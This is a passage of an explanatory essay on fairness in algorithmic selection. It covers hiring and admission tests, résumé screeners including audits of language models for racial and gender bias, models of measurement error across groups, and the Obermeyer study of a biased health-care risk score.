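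Some disparity remains, since 6.5 per cent is still below the 8 per cent that the four-fifths rule would call for. Berry, Lievens and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix*, examined combinations of six methods and found that leaving out cognitive tests usually lowered validity little or not at all and substantially reduced the disparity. Reaching the four-fifths threshold still required some loss of validity, though less than psychologists had believed. Other psychologists reject the revised corrections and think cognitive tests are more valid than Sackett and colleagues allow, so that dropping them would lower validity more. Both sides estimate averages over many jobs, and these averages don't show whether a given test measures every group equally well.

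### Résumé screeners that explore

Li, Raymond and Bergman, in *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), asked whether a screening algorithm's effect on diversity depends on its objective. They used past applications for professional jobs at a large American company to compare two algorithms. The first used the company's past hiring decisions to rank applicants only by how likely they were to be hired if interviewed. The second added a bonus for uncertainty, so an applicant with an unusual background could rank highly because there was little data on similar people and an interview could improve later predictions.

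Both algorithms picked candidates who were more likely to be hired than those the company's human screeners picked. But the predictive algorithm chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the screeners did, while the exploring algorithm more than doubled their share. The applicants and their résumés were the same, so the difference came from the goal of the selection.

The predictive algorithm therefore reduced diversity, as expected, while the exploring algorithm increased it. Part of the reason is that the exploring algorithm gives a bonus to applicants from groups the company has rarely interviewed, which here included Black and Hispanic applicants. At a company with a different interviewing history, the bonus could favour other groups. The results also come from simulations. The researchers knew hiring outcomes only for applicants the company had interviewed, so they had to estimate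 the outcomes for the rest. They also defined success as being hired, which shows that the company's interviewers liked a candidate but not that the candidate did the job well.

### Balanced shortlists and unbalanced hires

Many employers try to make hiring more diverse at the shortlist stage and leave the final choice unconstrained, partly because American law forbids hiring quotas. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* shows why a balanced shortlist can still lead to unbalanced hiring, even if the hiring manager has no bias. Suppose 700 men and 300 women apply, their scores have the same distribution, and an algorithm must shortlist 50 of each. It takes the top 7 per cent of the men and the top 17 per cent of the women, so the shortlisted women have lower scores on average. A manager who judges candidates as the algorithm does will prefer the men, which undoes much of the shortlist's balance.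 If the manager looks for something unrelated to the algorithm's scores, the shortlisted men and women will do equally well, and about half of the hires will be women.

To find out where real employers fall between these extremes, the study used records of about 799,000 applicants to eight American technology firms. The researchers trained one model to predict which applicants would pass the first screening and another to predict which would pass the manager's interview, and compared the two models' rankings. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.43, higher for finance and engineering jobs and lower for legal and personnel jobs, perhaps because résumés show technical skills more clearly.

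For jobs in which women were a minority of applicants, the researchers then simulated a rule requiring a balanced shortlist.

| Jobs | Women among applicants | Women on the shortlist | Women among finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| Engineering and technical | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Personnel | 41% | 50% | 46% |

The finalists are a model's output, not people the firms hired. The model also assumes that men's and women's scores have the same distribution, so the women's share would stay at 31 per cent without the rule, and the model can't show whether ordinary ranking reduces diversity. In a further simulation without that assumption, requiring equal selection rates for men and women would have slightly reduced the number of women, because screeners at these firms had already been passing women at a higher rate than men without any diversity rule.

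The researchers suggest choosing shortlists so that the men and women on them would appeal equally to the manager. In the simulations, this method produced the most diverse hires of the seven tested, with little loss of quality. But the method assumes that managers won't change how they judge candidates once they know about the policy.

### Language models as screeners

Employers now also use large language models to read and rate résumés. Researchers usually audit these models by giving them identical résumés with different names, so any difference in the ratings must come from the race or gender the name suggests. This directly tests whether a model treats similar applicants similarly, since the two applicants are alike in everything relevant to the job.

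*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how several models scored about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models rated women higher than comparable men overall, and Black men lower than other comparable candidates. At a typical hiring threshold, these differences would change a candidate's chances by about one to three percentage points.

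Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that instructing language models to avoid bias worked in simple tests but failed once they added realistic details, such as a description of the company or a requirement to accept only the top tenth of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

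The two audits used different prompts and tested different models, which newer ones have since replaced, so neither is a reliable guide to what a screener would do today. They also don't predict how diverse a cohort would be, because a model that ignored names completely would pass both and could still choose few people from a lower-scoring group.

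## When scores misjudge some applicants more than others

A screener that ignores names can still treat equally good applicants differently, because the information in their applications may be more accurate for some than for others.

Two applicants have a germane similarity if they perform similarly, whatever their scores. Heterogeneous measurement bias is error in scores whose size or direction differs between groups or individuals, so that equal scores no longer mean equal performance. With this bias, a selector who treats applicants with similar scores similarly may treat applicants with a germane similarity very differently.

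### A simple model of the errors

Suppose an applicant's score depends on performance as follows:

score = offset + slope × performance + noise

The offset is a fixed number of points added to or subtracted from the score. The slope is how many points the score rises for each extra point of performance. The noise is luck, such as a bad night's sleep before an exam. It averages zero and differs from one applicant to the next. A perfect measure would have an offset of 0, a slope of 1 and no noise.

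An error that lowers every applicant's score equally doesn't change their ranking. If all applicants score 0.5 too low, the cutoff for 100 places also falls by 0.5, and the same 100 people get in. The gaps between scores stay the same, so a similarity metric based on scores gives the same distances. The error would matter only if the selector used a fixed pass mark. But if only group B's scores are 0.5 too low, comparisons within B remain correct, while each member of B ranks below members of A who would perform up to 0.5 worse.

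A positive slope that everyone shares also preserves the ranking, but it changes the distances between applicants. With a slope of 2, a metric based on scores puts applicants twice as far apart, so individual fairness permits twice the difference in their chances of selection.

When the slope is lower in one group, that group's scores are closer together. Suppose performance has the same bell-shaped distribution in A and B, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the slope is 1 in A and 0.8 in B. Strong members of B then look weaker than they are, and weak members look stronger. With 100 places, a cutoff rule gives B about 12, although B should have 20. With 900 places, B gets about 188, slightly more than its proportionate 180, because few of its members score low enough to be rejected.

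*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) describes a model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which the selector sees the true quality of candidates from one group but unknowingly divides the quality of candidates from the other by a number β greater than 1. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that if this bias is large enough, requiring the selector to interview at least one candidate from the undervalued group raises the expected quality of the people selected.

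Noise of the same size for everyone makes scores less accurate, but it does not favour either group if performance has the same distribution in both. Two applicants with identical performance will still score differently, by 0.56 on average if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and either is equally likely to score higher. When the noise is larger in one group than in the other, the effects are harder to see and depend on how the selector responds to the difference in noise.

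### The same pool with equal performance

Suppose that performance has the same distribution in both groups of the pool of 1,000, that A's scores are accurate, and that every score in B is 0.5 too low. The scores are the same as before, so a cutoff rule still selects everyone who scores above about 1.2 and gives B about 9 of the 100 places.

About 23 members of B would perform above 1.2, but 14 of them miss out only because of the error. With correct scores, the cutoff would be about 1.28 and a tenth of each group would get in, including 20 members of B. B therefore loses 11 places because of the error. The members of B who lose these places would perform between 1.28 and 1.71, while the members of A who replace them would perform between 1.21 and 1.28.

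The error lowers the cohort's average performance only slightly, from 1.75 to 1.73. A selector who tracks only that average would hardly notice, though 11 applicants lose places they should have had. Taking the top tenth of each group by score produces exactly the correct cohort. This step seemed to sacrifice a little quality for diversity when scores were treated as performance, but it slightly improves quality if the groups perform equally well.

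One applicant from A and one from B would both perform at 1.4. The applicant from A scores 1.4 and gets a place. The applicant from B scores 0.9 and does not, even though the two are similar in the relevant respect. A third applicant, from A, also scores 0.9 and would perform at 0.9. The selector treats this applicant and the one from B identically because their scores are equal, although the one from B would perform half a point better.

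A smoother rule reduces the damage but does not remove it. Under the rule that gives each applicant a chance of 0.2 × max(0, score + 0.27), the applicant from A who scores 1.4 has a 33 per cent chance of a place and the equally good applicant from B has a 23 per cent chance. The gap is 10 percentage points, compared with 100 under the cutoff. In general, if a rule changes an applicant's chance by at most 0.2 per point of score, an error of half a point can change that chance by at most 0.1. Individual fairness towards scores therefore gives some protection against errors in the scores, and it gives more when the metric allows chances to rise only slowly with the score.

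Whether the smoother rule is individually fair depends on the metric. If the metric tracks scores, the two applicants are 0.1 apart and their chances may differ by up to 0.1, so an auditor would find no violation. If it tracks performance, the distance between them is 0 and any gap in their chances breaks the Lipschitz condition. Dwork and colleagues wanted the metric to reflect how similar people truly are for the task, so by their standard the score-based metric is at fault.

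### Construct, observed and decision spaces

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace many disagreements about fair algorithms to confusing what selectors measure with what they want to know. They distinguish three spaces, each a set of points with a distance between every pair.

The construct space holds the qualities on which the selector would ideally base its decision, and its distances correctly capture how similar people are for the task. The observed space holds what the selector can measure, and the decision space holds the outcomes. For example, a college might want students with grit, meaning perseverance and passion for a goal. Grit belongs to the construct space, applicants' questionnaire ratings of their own grit belong to the observed space, and admission or rejection belongs to the decision space. An employer might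 want to know how well applicants understand a job, but count their years of experience instead. In the pool of A and B, performance is the construct and the test score is the observation.

Friedler and colleagues define a decision process as fair if any two people within a small distance ε of each other in the construct space receive outcomes within a small distance ε′ of each other in the decision space. This definition doesn't use the observed space, which is all the selector has to work with. Friedler and colleagues also interpret Dwork and colleagues' similarity metric as a distance in the construct space, and point out that nobody can know this distance without assuming something about how observations relate to constructs.

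They describe two such assumptions. "What you see is what you get" means that the distance between any two people is almost the same in the observed space as in the construct space, differing by perhaps 0.01. An offset shared by everyone would satisfy this, but an offset of half a point for B alone would not. "We're all equal" means that the groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space, so the earthmover distance between them is small. Individuals can still differ by any amount, and the scores can contain any kind of error.

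People may hold the second assumption because they believe the groups are equally able. Or they may think the groups differ for reasons outside the applicants' control, such as the quality of the neighbourhood school, and that a selector should therefore treat the groups as if they were equal. Friedler and colleagues use one axiom for both views because the mathematics is the same, but the consequences for the cohort differ. If the groups are equally able, taking the top tenth of each raises the cohort's average performance. If B's lower scores reflect a real difference in preparation, the same policy lowers the average by about 0.03, and the selector has to justify that loss on moral grounds.

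The choice also depends on what the college wants to reward. If it wants to reward achievement at the time of application, it might reasonably take grades and test scores at face value, unless it thinks the test questions favour some cultures. If it wants to reward potential at birth, they are much less direct evidence. Friedler and colleagues cite the economist John Roemer, who holds that people should be held responsible for their own effort and choices but not for the circumstances of their birth. On that view, the disagreement is partly about the age at which society should stop compensating for unequal circumstances.

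### What each assumption allows a selector to guarantee

Individual fairness works as intended when scores closely reflect the true differences between applicants. Suppose distances between scores differ from true distances by at most δ, and the selection rule changes distances by at most a further δ′. Two people at a true distance of *d* then receive outcomes at most *d* + δ + δ′ apart. Friedler and colleagues use this bound to prove that a rule which treats similar observations similarly also treats similar people similarly. The proof requires outcomes that can vary gradually, such as chances of admission, so it does not cover cutoff rules or other plain yes-or-no decisions.

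Ordinary random noise does not change this picture much. It makes decisions less fair for everyone, and Friedler and colleagues think standard methods for learning from noisy data can handle it. They are concerned with error that moves groups relative to one another. They measure this as group skew, the change in the distances between groups from one space to another, divided by the average change within groups. They call high skew between the construct space and the observed space structural bias, and they call a selection process non-discriminatory if the skew between the construct space and the decision space is low.

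Under structural bias, a rule that is individually fair with respect to scores carries their error into its decisions. For example, the smooth rule for A and B gives B 12 places, when equal performance would give it 20. Friedler and colleagues prove that if the groups are in fact equal, a rule that gives them similar outcomes is non-discriminatory. The groups are close together in the construct space by assumption and in the decision space by design, so the distance between them can't change much from one space to the other.

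Equalising selection rates overcorrects if the groups do differ. Suppose that half of the half-point gap between A and B is error and half is real. B would get about 14 places with correct scores, but it gets 9 under the cutoff rule and 20 under equal selection rates. Friedler and colleagues describe this case in general terms and say that equalising selection rates discriminates against the better-performing group, because some of its members receive worse decisions than less able members of the other group.

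They conclude that no mechanism can guarantee fairness if there may be structural bias. The pool of A and B shows why. If all the scores are accurate, a member of A and a member of B who both score 0.9 are equally good and should have equal chances. If B's scores are 0.5 too low, the member of B who scores 0.9 is as good as a member of A who scores 1.4 and should have the same chance as that person. The selector sees the same scores in both cases. To treat equals equally in both, it would have to give members of A the same chance at 0.9 as at 1.4, and likewise for every other pair of scores half a point apart. If a higher score never lowers anyone's chance, the selector must then use a flat lottery, which gives everyone the same chance.

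Bias in the scores causes this difficulty only when the selector doesn't know its size. A selector who knew that every score in B was 0.5 too low could add the points back and then treat everyone fairly. Friedler and colleagues likewise say that the metric is unknowable unless scores are accurate or somebody supplies the relation between scores and constructs. Joseph and colleagues' method is an attempt to discover that relation by learning from experience what a given application means in each group.

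The two assumptions can both be true or both be false. If the groups are equally able and the scores are accurate, both are true, and individual fairness leads to nearly equal selection rates without any special effort. Both are false if the groups differ somewhat and the scores exaggerate the difference. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, think neither assumption is likely to be true in practice. They propose a range of intermediate assumptions, with a parameter for how strongly the data are biased against a group. A comparable parameter for A and B would be the share of the gap in scores that is due to error. B should get 9 places if none of the gap is due to error, 14 if half of it is and 20 if all of it is.

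Yeom and Tschantz also offer a standard that does not depend on which assumption is correct. A model should avoid disparity amplification, which occurs when its decisions differ between groups by more than the groups differ in true quality. For instance, if 60 per cent of A and 50 per cent of B would complete a course, selection rates may differ by up to 10 percentage points, but a larger gap needs explaining. People who want to avoid amplification and think all groups are equal will ask for equal selection rates. Those who trust the data instead will accept a weaker test, equalized odds, which requires equal selection rates only among people with the same recorded outcome, such as those who went on to graduate. Two people can therefore agree about what discrimination is but choose different tests because they disagree about the data.

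Usually nobody can check for disparity amplification directly, because nobody can observe applicants' true quality. Yeom and Tschantz value the concept because it clarifies what the practical tests assume. They treat a failed test as a reason to investigate, and warn that an algorithm that simply removes the disparity may make the model discriminatory in some other way. Their standard applies only to groups, so a selector could satisfy it by admitting the right number of people from B, even if it chose the wrong ones.

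### When one group's scores are noisier

Scores can be correct on average in both groups and still mislead a selector if they contain more random error for one group than for the other. Emelianov and colleagues give two reasons for this difference. Members of some groups may have scores that vary more from one test to another. Selectors may also judge members of some groups less precisely because they have less experience with them. For example, a recruiter can usually assess applicants from schools in their own country better than applicants from abroad. Similarly, boards that choose chief executives have seen few women in the job. From 2016 to 2020, only one of France's 40 largest listed companies had a woman in charge.

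Suppose performance in both groups has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The noise in the scores has a variance of 0.25 in A and 1 in B, and there is no offset. An applicant from each group scores 1.5. Far more people perform near 0 than near 1.5, so a score this high probably includes some good luck, and more of it in B, where luck plays a larger part. The best estimate of an applicant's performance is a weighted average of the score and the group's average:

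estimate = *w* × score + (1 − *w*) × group average

*w* = variance of performance ÷ (variance of performance + variance of noise)

In A the weight on the score is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8, and in B it is 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5. The same score of 1.5 therefore gives an estimate of 1.2 for the applicant from A and 0.75 for the applicant from B. As the noise in a group's scores grows, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate for each applicant approaches the group average.

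Emelianov, Gast and colleagues compare two selectors in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*. The naive selector ranks everyone by score, either because it does not know about the noise in the scores or because it is not allowed to use group membership. The Bayesian selector knows how noisy each group's scores are and ranks people by estimated performance. They also consider a rule that requires each group's selection rate to be at least some fraction γ of the other's. This is the four-fifths rule when γ is 0.8 and statistical parity when γ is 1.

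The table shows the results of these selectors for the pool of 800 and 200 applicants with 100 places. The last two columns show how likely an applicant with a performance of 2, who should be among the strongest two or three per cent, is to get a place.

| Selector | Cutoff score in A | Cutoff score in B | Places for B | Average performance | Chance for a strong applicant from A | Chance for a strong applicant from B |
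|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.5 | 1.5 | 29 | 1.47 | 84% | 69% |
| Parity | 1.4 | 1.8 | 20 | 1.50 | 87% | 57% |
| Bayesian | 1.4 | 2.2 | 12 | 1.51 | 90% | 42% |

The naive selector takes too many people from the group with noisier scores because extreme scores are more common there. The Bayesian selector discounts high scores in that group and takes too few. Emelianov and colleagues prove that, if performance has the same bell-shaped distribution in both groups and the scores have no offset, both patterns hold whenever fewer than half of the applicants get a place and reverse when more than half do.

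Parity lies between the two, which explains its effect on quality. When exactly half of the applicants get in, it leaves the cohort's average performance unchanged. Otherwise it raises the average for a naive selector and lowers it for a Bayesian selector, which already makes the best use of the available information. A looser requirement such as the four-fifths rule never lowers the naive selector's average and may raise it. Emelianov and colleagues prove a limit on the Bayesian selector's loss. In this pool the limit is about 4 per cent, and the actual loss is less than 1 per cent.

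These proofs assume bell-shaped distributions and very large pools. In simulations of 10,000 candidates with other distributions of quality, parity occasionally made a naive selector's cohort worse, but never by more than 0.1 per cent, while the gains reached 60 per cent. A pool of 50 candidates gave similar results to an infinite one. The earlier paper also covers a selector who makes a shortlist from noisy scores and then learns each shortlisted candidate's true quality. Parity on the shortlist helps if the shortlist is very long or has only slightly more candidates than there are places, but it can do some harm at lengths in between.

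Parity can take places away from a minority. In the example, B is the smaller group, and parity cuts its places from 29 to 20 if the selector was naive. Emelianov and colleagues accept that this seems odd, but reply that when the noise comes from a selector's inexperience with a minority, the selector will more often behave like the Bayesian one and discount what it does not know how to interpret. Parity then raises B's places from 12 to 20. The naive selector better describes a college that must rank everyone by the same standardised test, where the noisier group may well be the majority.

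The Bayesian selector's behaviour resembles what economists call statistical discrimination. Emelianov and colleagues trace it to Phelps, who used it to explain racial differences in wages. Suppose an employer pays workers according to their expected productivity but can assess one race less precisely. The employer will pay members of that race less than others who make an equally strong impression, even if the two races are equally productive and the employer has no prejudice.

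For similar treatment, the last two columns of the table matter more than the number of places. The two strong applicants are similar in the relevant respect, but the one from B has a worse chance under every selector, even the naive one that favours B overall. Weak applicants from B benefit. Under the naive selector, one with a performance of 0 has a 7 per cent chance of a place, while an equally weak applicant from A has almost none. Unequal noise thus shifts chances from the best members of the noisy group to its weaker ones. No choice of cutoff can undo that, because the scores do not contain the information needed, but better measurement can. If each member of B took the test four times and the selector used the average, the variance of the noise would fall from 1 to 0.25, the same as in A.

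Offsets and unequal noise can also occur together. Suppose B's scores are both noisier and 0.5 too low. The noise puts more of B's applicants above a high cutoff, and the offset puts fewer there. With 46 places the two effects cancel, and a naive selector chooses from both groups at the same rate but still misjudges people in both. With 100 places the selector gives B about 18. Emelianov and colleagues show that in such mixed cases parity lowers a naive selector's average quality for a range of cohort sizes, and 100 places is within that range here. Parity would raise B's places from 18 to 20, slightly further from the 12 that a Bayesian selector would choose.

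### Bias that varies within a group

So far every member of a group has had the same offset. Suppose instead that the test scores half of B's applicants 1 point too low and measures the other half accurately. This might happen if the first half went to schools that never taught the test's format. The average error in B is still 0.5 points, and performance still has the same distribution in A and B, and in each half of B.

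Adding 0.5 to every score in B corrects the group's average but leaves every individual score wrong. Scores in the understated half are still 0.5 too low, and scores in the accurately measured half are now 0.5 too high. The new cutoff is 1.31. An applicant from the accurately measured half with a performance of 0.85 now has a score of 1.35 and gets a place, while an applicant from the understated half with a performance of 1.8 has a score of 1.3 and does not.

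| Rule for 100 places | Places for the understated half of B | Places for the accurately measured half | Places for B in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff on the original scores | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Cutoff after adding 0.5 to everyone in B | 3 | 21 | 24 |
| Top tenth of each group by score | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Cutoff on correct scores | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The adjustment doubles B's places, but nearly all of the gain goes to people whose scores were already accurate. Taking the top tenth of each group gives B exactly the number of places it should have, so the cohort is representative and the selection rates are equal. However, the half whose scores are too low still get only 3 of the 10 places they would have earned. A selector who checked only the cohort's group composition would miss this.

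Friedler and colleagues' measure of structural bias, group skew, would not detect this problem either. It divides the change in distances between groups by the average change within them. When all of B has the same offset, distances within B do not change, and the skew is very high. When only half of B has an offset, distances within B change a great deal, which lowers the skew even though individuals are, if anything, worse off, since some of them now lose a full point. Their theorem about equal groups still holds for A and B as wholes, but it does not protect the understated half.

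If the selector can see who went to which school, it can treat the half of B whose scores are too low as a separate group and add 1 point to their scores only. Members of A who went to the same schools would need the same adjustment, but they wouldn't get it from a correction for B as a whole. If the selector can't tell the two halves apart, the varying error works much like noise. The selector can then correct the average error of −0.5 in B's scores, but not the additional variance of 0.25.

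## Whether a score gap reflects performance or the measure

A selector can correct only the scoring errors it knows about. In the pool of 1,000, B's average score is half a point below A's. The scores would be the same whether B performed half a point worse or the test scored everyone in B half a point too low. But applicants from A and B with equal scores are equally good, and should have equal chances, only if the test is accurate.

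A larger pool would not show whether a score gap reflects performance or the measure, because both explanations fit any number of scores. Kusner and Loftus argue more generally, in a 2020 article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in the course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, that many different causal models can produce the same data. Researchers therefore usually need experiments, expert knowledge or explicit assumptions to choose between them. For selection tests, the most common extra evidence is a record of how selected applicants later performed.

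### Three kinds of invariance

A test has measurement invariance if people with equal performance have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Two equally good applicants can still get different scores by luck, but luck must affect both groups in the same way. In the model of scores, the offset, the slope and the amount of noise must be the same in A and B.

Prediction invariance means that equal scores predict equal outcomes in every group. The outcome is something the selector records later, such as college grades or a supervisor's rating. If members of B do better than members of A with the same scores, the test underpredicts B's outcomes, and if they do worse, it overpredicts them. In 1968, Cleary proposed prediction invariance as the definition of an unbiased test, and American professional testing standards later endorsed it.

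Selection invariance means that selection is equally accurate in every group. Once the selector has defined which applicants are suitable, for instance everyone who would perform above a certain level, four rates must be the same across groups.

| Rate | Definition |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of suitable applicants who get a place |
| Specificity | Share of unsuitable applicants who do not get a place |
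| Positive predictive value | Share of accepted applicants who are suitable |
| Negative predictive value | Share of rejected applicants who are unsuitable |

Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) explain in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* why even a good test generally can't have all three kinds of invariance if the groups differ in average ability.

### Why an accurate test can overpredict

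Suppose the gap in performance is real, with an average of 0 in A and −0.5 in B and a variance of 1 in each group. The test has no offset, and its noise has a variance of 0.25 in both groups, so it has measurement invariance. The best estimate of an applicant's performance is then 0.8 × score + 0.2 × group average, which is 0.1 lower for B than for A at any given score. A high score in B is more likely to include good luck, because fewer people in B perform that well. The test therefore overpredicts B's performance even though it measures both groups in the same way.

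Borsboom and colleagues cite Millsap's proof that, apart from some unusual cases, a test can't have both measurement invariance and prediction invariance when groups differ in what it measures. To make this test predict equally well for A and B, its designers would have to lower every B score by 0.125. Applicants from B would then score lower than equally good applicants from A.

The table shows what a selector would find if it could later observe everyone's performance without error. The gap in average scores is always 0.5, but how much of it reflects a difference in performance varies.

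| Real difference in performance | Error in B's scores | B's performance compared with A's at the same score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.4 higher |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.15 higher |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | equal |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 lower |

So the test is probably biased against B if B does clearly better than its scores predict, but it may well be accurate if B does slightly worse. If B does just as well as its scores predict, a fifth of the gap here is error, though many people would take that result as proof that the test is unbiased.

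The direction in which a test seems biased can also depend on whether we compare students with the same scores or students with the same grades. Suppose the gap is real and the test unbiased, but the selector can observe performance only through college grades, which are as noisy as the scores. Students from B get grades 0.1 lower on average than students from A with the same scores, so the test seems to favour B. But they also have scores 0.1 lower on average than students from A with the same grades, so the test seems biased against B.

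Partly for this reason, Borsboom and colleagues prefer measurement invariance as the standard for a test. They also object that the choice of outcome, and of when to record it, is partly arbitrary. But measurement invariance is hard to check, since nobody can observe ability directly. Test designers look for questions that members of one group find harder than equally able members of another, using scores on the rest of the test to judge who is equally able. This can expose a question that favours some cultures, but not an error that affects every question equally, because the rest of the test would then understate the group's ability by the same amount.

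A test can also measure one ability in the same way for everyone and still be a poor guide to performance, which usually depends on other things. A typing test, for example, may measure typing speed without bias but still be a biased measure of who would do the job well.

### Why an accurate test can select less accurately in one group

Borsboom and colleagues illustrate the conflict between measurement invariance and selection invariance with candidates whose ability is either 1 or 2. All of them are suitable, because anyone with an ability above 0 is. Scores equal ability plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the selector accepts everyone who scores above 0. A candidate with an ability of 1 has a 16 per cent chance of being wrongly rejected, and one with an ability of 2 has a 2 per cent chance, whichever group they belong to.

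In the group with the lower average, 80 per cent of candidates have an ability of 1 and 20 per cent have an ability of 2. In the other group, the proportions are reversed. The selector therefore wrongly rejects about 13 per cent of the lower group and 5 per cent of the higher group, even though candidates of equal ability have equal chances.

This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup disappears or reverses in the combined data. Most mistakes happen near the cutoff, and suitable members of the group with the lower average are more often near it. Borsboom and colleagues prove that if ability has a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in both groups, sensitivity and positive predictive value are always higher in the group with the higher average. Specificity and negative predictive value are higher in the other group. If the spreads also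 differ, the pattern may change, but at least some of the rates still differ between the groups.

Suppose that in the pool of A and B the gap is real, the test has the same noise as before, and the suitable applicants are the 100 who would perform best. A cutoff rule with 100 places accepts 69 per cent of the suitable applicants in A and 65 per cent of those in B. The groups differ more in the share of accepted applicants who are suitable, which is 69 per cent for A but only 59 per cent for B. In simulations with a gap twice as large, Borsboom and colleagues found differences of 5 to 10 percentage points in sensitivity (the share of suitable applicants who are accepted). Differences in positive predictive value (the share of accepted applicants who are suitable) reached 20 points when the test was less reliable.

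A higher dropout rate among students from B is therefore weak evidence that the test, or the college, favoured them. Borsboom and colleagues worry that people will notice such differences and treat them as grounds for prejudice, which could harm the group's later performance.

A selector could improve its estimates by taking each group's average into account, but people with the same score would then get different results. Borsboom and colleagues quote the statistician Howard Wainer, who accepts this when a test is a measurement, as in medical diagnosis, but not when it is a contest for places. They tend to agree with him, and propose giving extra questions to everyone who scores near the cutoff, which would reduce the difference in accuracy between the groups without treating them differently.

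### Equal risk scores and unequal illness

The best-known case of a biased measure comes from health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. The study used the risk scores, medical records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the extra care automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

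The algorithm did not use race, but at the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

However, it predicted patients' medical costs instead of their illness. The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to care, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases.

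In testing terms, the scores came close to prediction invariance for cost, but cost did not have measurement invariance as a measure of illness. Noise alone could have produced some of the difference in illness at equal scores. Black patients in the sample had more chronic conditions on average, 1.9 against 1.2, so a noisy but unbiased score would have left them somewhat sicker than white patients with the same score. The second comparison matters because noise of that kind would not make equally ill patients cost different amounts.

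To estimate the bias's effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers then trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

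| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. Those patients accounted for more of the illness but less of the cost. For a programme meant to help the sickest patients, this improves both accuracy and diversity. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84 per cent.

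A reply in Healthcare Finance News called the researchers' conclusions misleading because the cost model was only one of many inputs and doctors were supposed to use their own knowledge of each patient. The doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

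Later researchers have used the case to develop other checks. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of predictors and target affects which patients an algorithm identifies. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method for finding the least biased of several possible targets, though such a method can compare only recorded outcomes. Its developers tried it on a sample of 1,024 patients.

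### Admission tests

Colleges face the same problem with the SAT and ACT. In *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025) analysed the first-year grades of 14,620 students who entered several Ivy-Plus colleges between 2017 and 2023. Among students with similar backgrounds and high school grades, those with a perfect SAT score of 1600 had first-year averages 0.43 points higher, on a four-point scale, than those with 1200. High school grades predicted much less, as the difference between a perfect 4.0 average and a 3.2 corresponded to less than 0.1 points in college.

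One study looked for bias by comparing the college grades of students from different groups who had equal test scores. If coaching had inflated wealthier students' scores, disadvantaged students with the same scores should have done better in college, but they did not. At an SAT score of 1400, students from less advantaged high schools had grade averages 0.03 points lower than others, which could be chance. First-generation students, whose parents did not go to college, were 0.07 points lower. Students from underrepresented racial and ethnic groups were 0.11 points lower, about the difference that 100 SAT points predicts.

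Overprediction of this kind is common in studies of American tests. Borsboom and colleagues think noise may be partly responsible, since it makes even an unbiased test overpredict for a group with a lower average. But noise probably explains little of the 0.11 points. If the groups' true preparation differed by the equivalent of 100 SAT points, and noise made up a fifth of the variance in scores, noise would produce an expected shortfall of less than 0.03 points.

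The way colleges chose these students may explain more. Friedman and colleagues had college grades only for people who enrolled, and a student who gets in with a low score usually has some other strength. They argue that this doesn't affect their check for bias if those strengths relate to scores in the same way in every group. That assumption is doubtful for race, because all of these students applied when colleges could still use racial preferences. An underrepresented student may therefore have needed fewer other strengths than another student with the same score. If those strengths also help students get good grades, the comparison would make the test look less biased against underrepresented students than it is.

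Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025), in *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*, found much the same at Dartmouth, where SAT scores alone explained 22 per cent of the variation in first-year grades and high school grades alone explained 9 per cent. The relationship between scores and college grades was similar for more and less advantaged students.

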